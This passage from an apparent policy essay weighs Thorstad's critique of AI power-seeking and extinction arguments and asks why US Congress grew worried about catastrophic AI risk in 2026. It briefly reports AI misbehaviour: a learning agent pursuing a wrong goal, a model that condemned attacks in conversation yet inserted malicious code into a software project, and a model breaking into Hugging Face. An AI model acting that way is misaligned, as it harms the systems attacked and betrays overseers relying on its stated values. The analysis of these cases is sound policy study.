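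Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents will seek power. The argument for extinction needs a third, stronger still, that they will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

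AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that this is a long way from a system that would accept the end of human control to achieve its goal. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking do not show that AI systems would go that far.

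The GPT-4o conversation is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act badly. In the UK institute's investigation, the Anthropic model often said, when asked separately, that an attack like its own would be harmful. But malicious code in a software project is very far from permanent control over humanity, so the incident does not supply the step that he says is missing.

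Thorstad's criticism applies to only some of the scenarios that officials hear. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a virus already has a harmful goal, so nobody has to show that the chatbot would seek power. Thorstad also doesn't claim to have proved that AI systems are safe. *Big bang, low bar* relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Officials could find Thorstad convincing and still want advanced models tested, but they would have less reason to treat extinction as so probable that other harms must wait.

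### Why did officials become more worried?

Congress's concern about catastrophic risk rose sharply in August and September 2026. Donors had been paying for AI advisers in Washington since at least 2019, so their money alone cannot explain the timing, and several other causes fit it better.

The incidents are the most obvious explanation. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on what they called "warning shots", and cited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also links the new proposals to recent cyber incidents. One of the ten, Jay Obernolte, had opposed licensing in 2024, but he had co-written a draft law on advanced models by June 2026, so the summer's events don't fully explain his interest.

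Progress in AI also matters, because a model has to be able to write working code before it can break into computer systems. A few members of Congress who take AI safety seriously can judge that progress for themselves. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer has been studying for a master's in machine learning.

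Company leaders have also brought the scenario to Congress themselves, without the help of a think tank. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that Sanders based his case partly on such admissions when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher's resignation and a call for a slower pace by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added to the pressure that month. Critics can reasonably suspect that warnings about a product's power also advertise it.

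Voters' concerns probably explain more about the measures on children and deepfakes. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and elected politicians have good reason to notice that. But concern about one kind of harm can also reinforce concern about the other. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led 18 members in demanding hearings with AI company chiefs. In their letter, described in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), the members complained about models that hack other organisations and about the millions of workers who might lose their jobs.

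Campaign money is harder to treat as a separate cause. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on 2026 election races. Some donors said they were trying to stop industry money from silencing candidates. Leading the Future, a group funded by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. The safety donors overlap with the circles that finance fellows and think tanks, so their campaign spending is partly the same influence. That spending also came too late to explain why senators such as Blumenthal were worried in 2023.

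The incidents therefore explain the timing better than the advice does, though advisers may have had more effect on the remedies. RAND's experts recommended outside testing and licensing in 2023, three years before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so members who suddenly wanted to act already had proposals to choose from.
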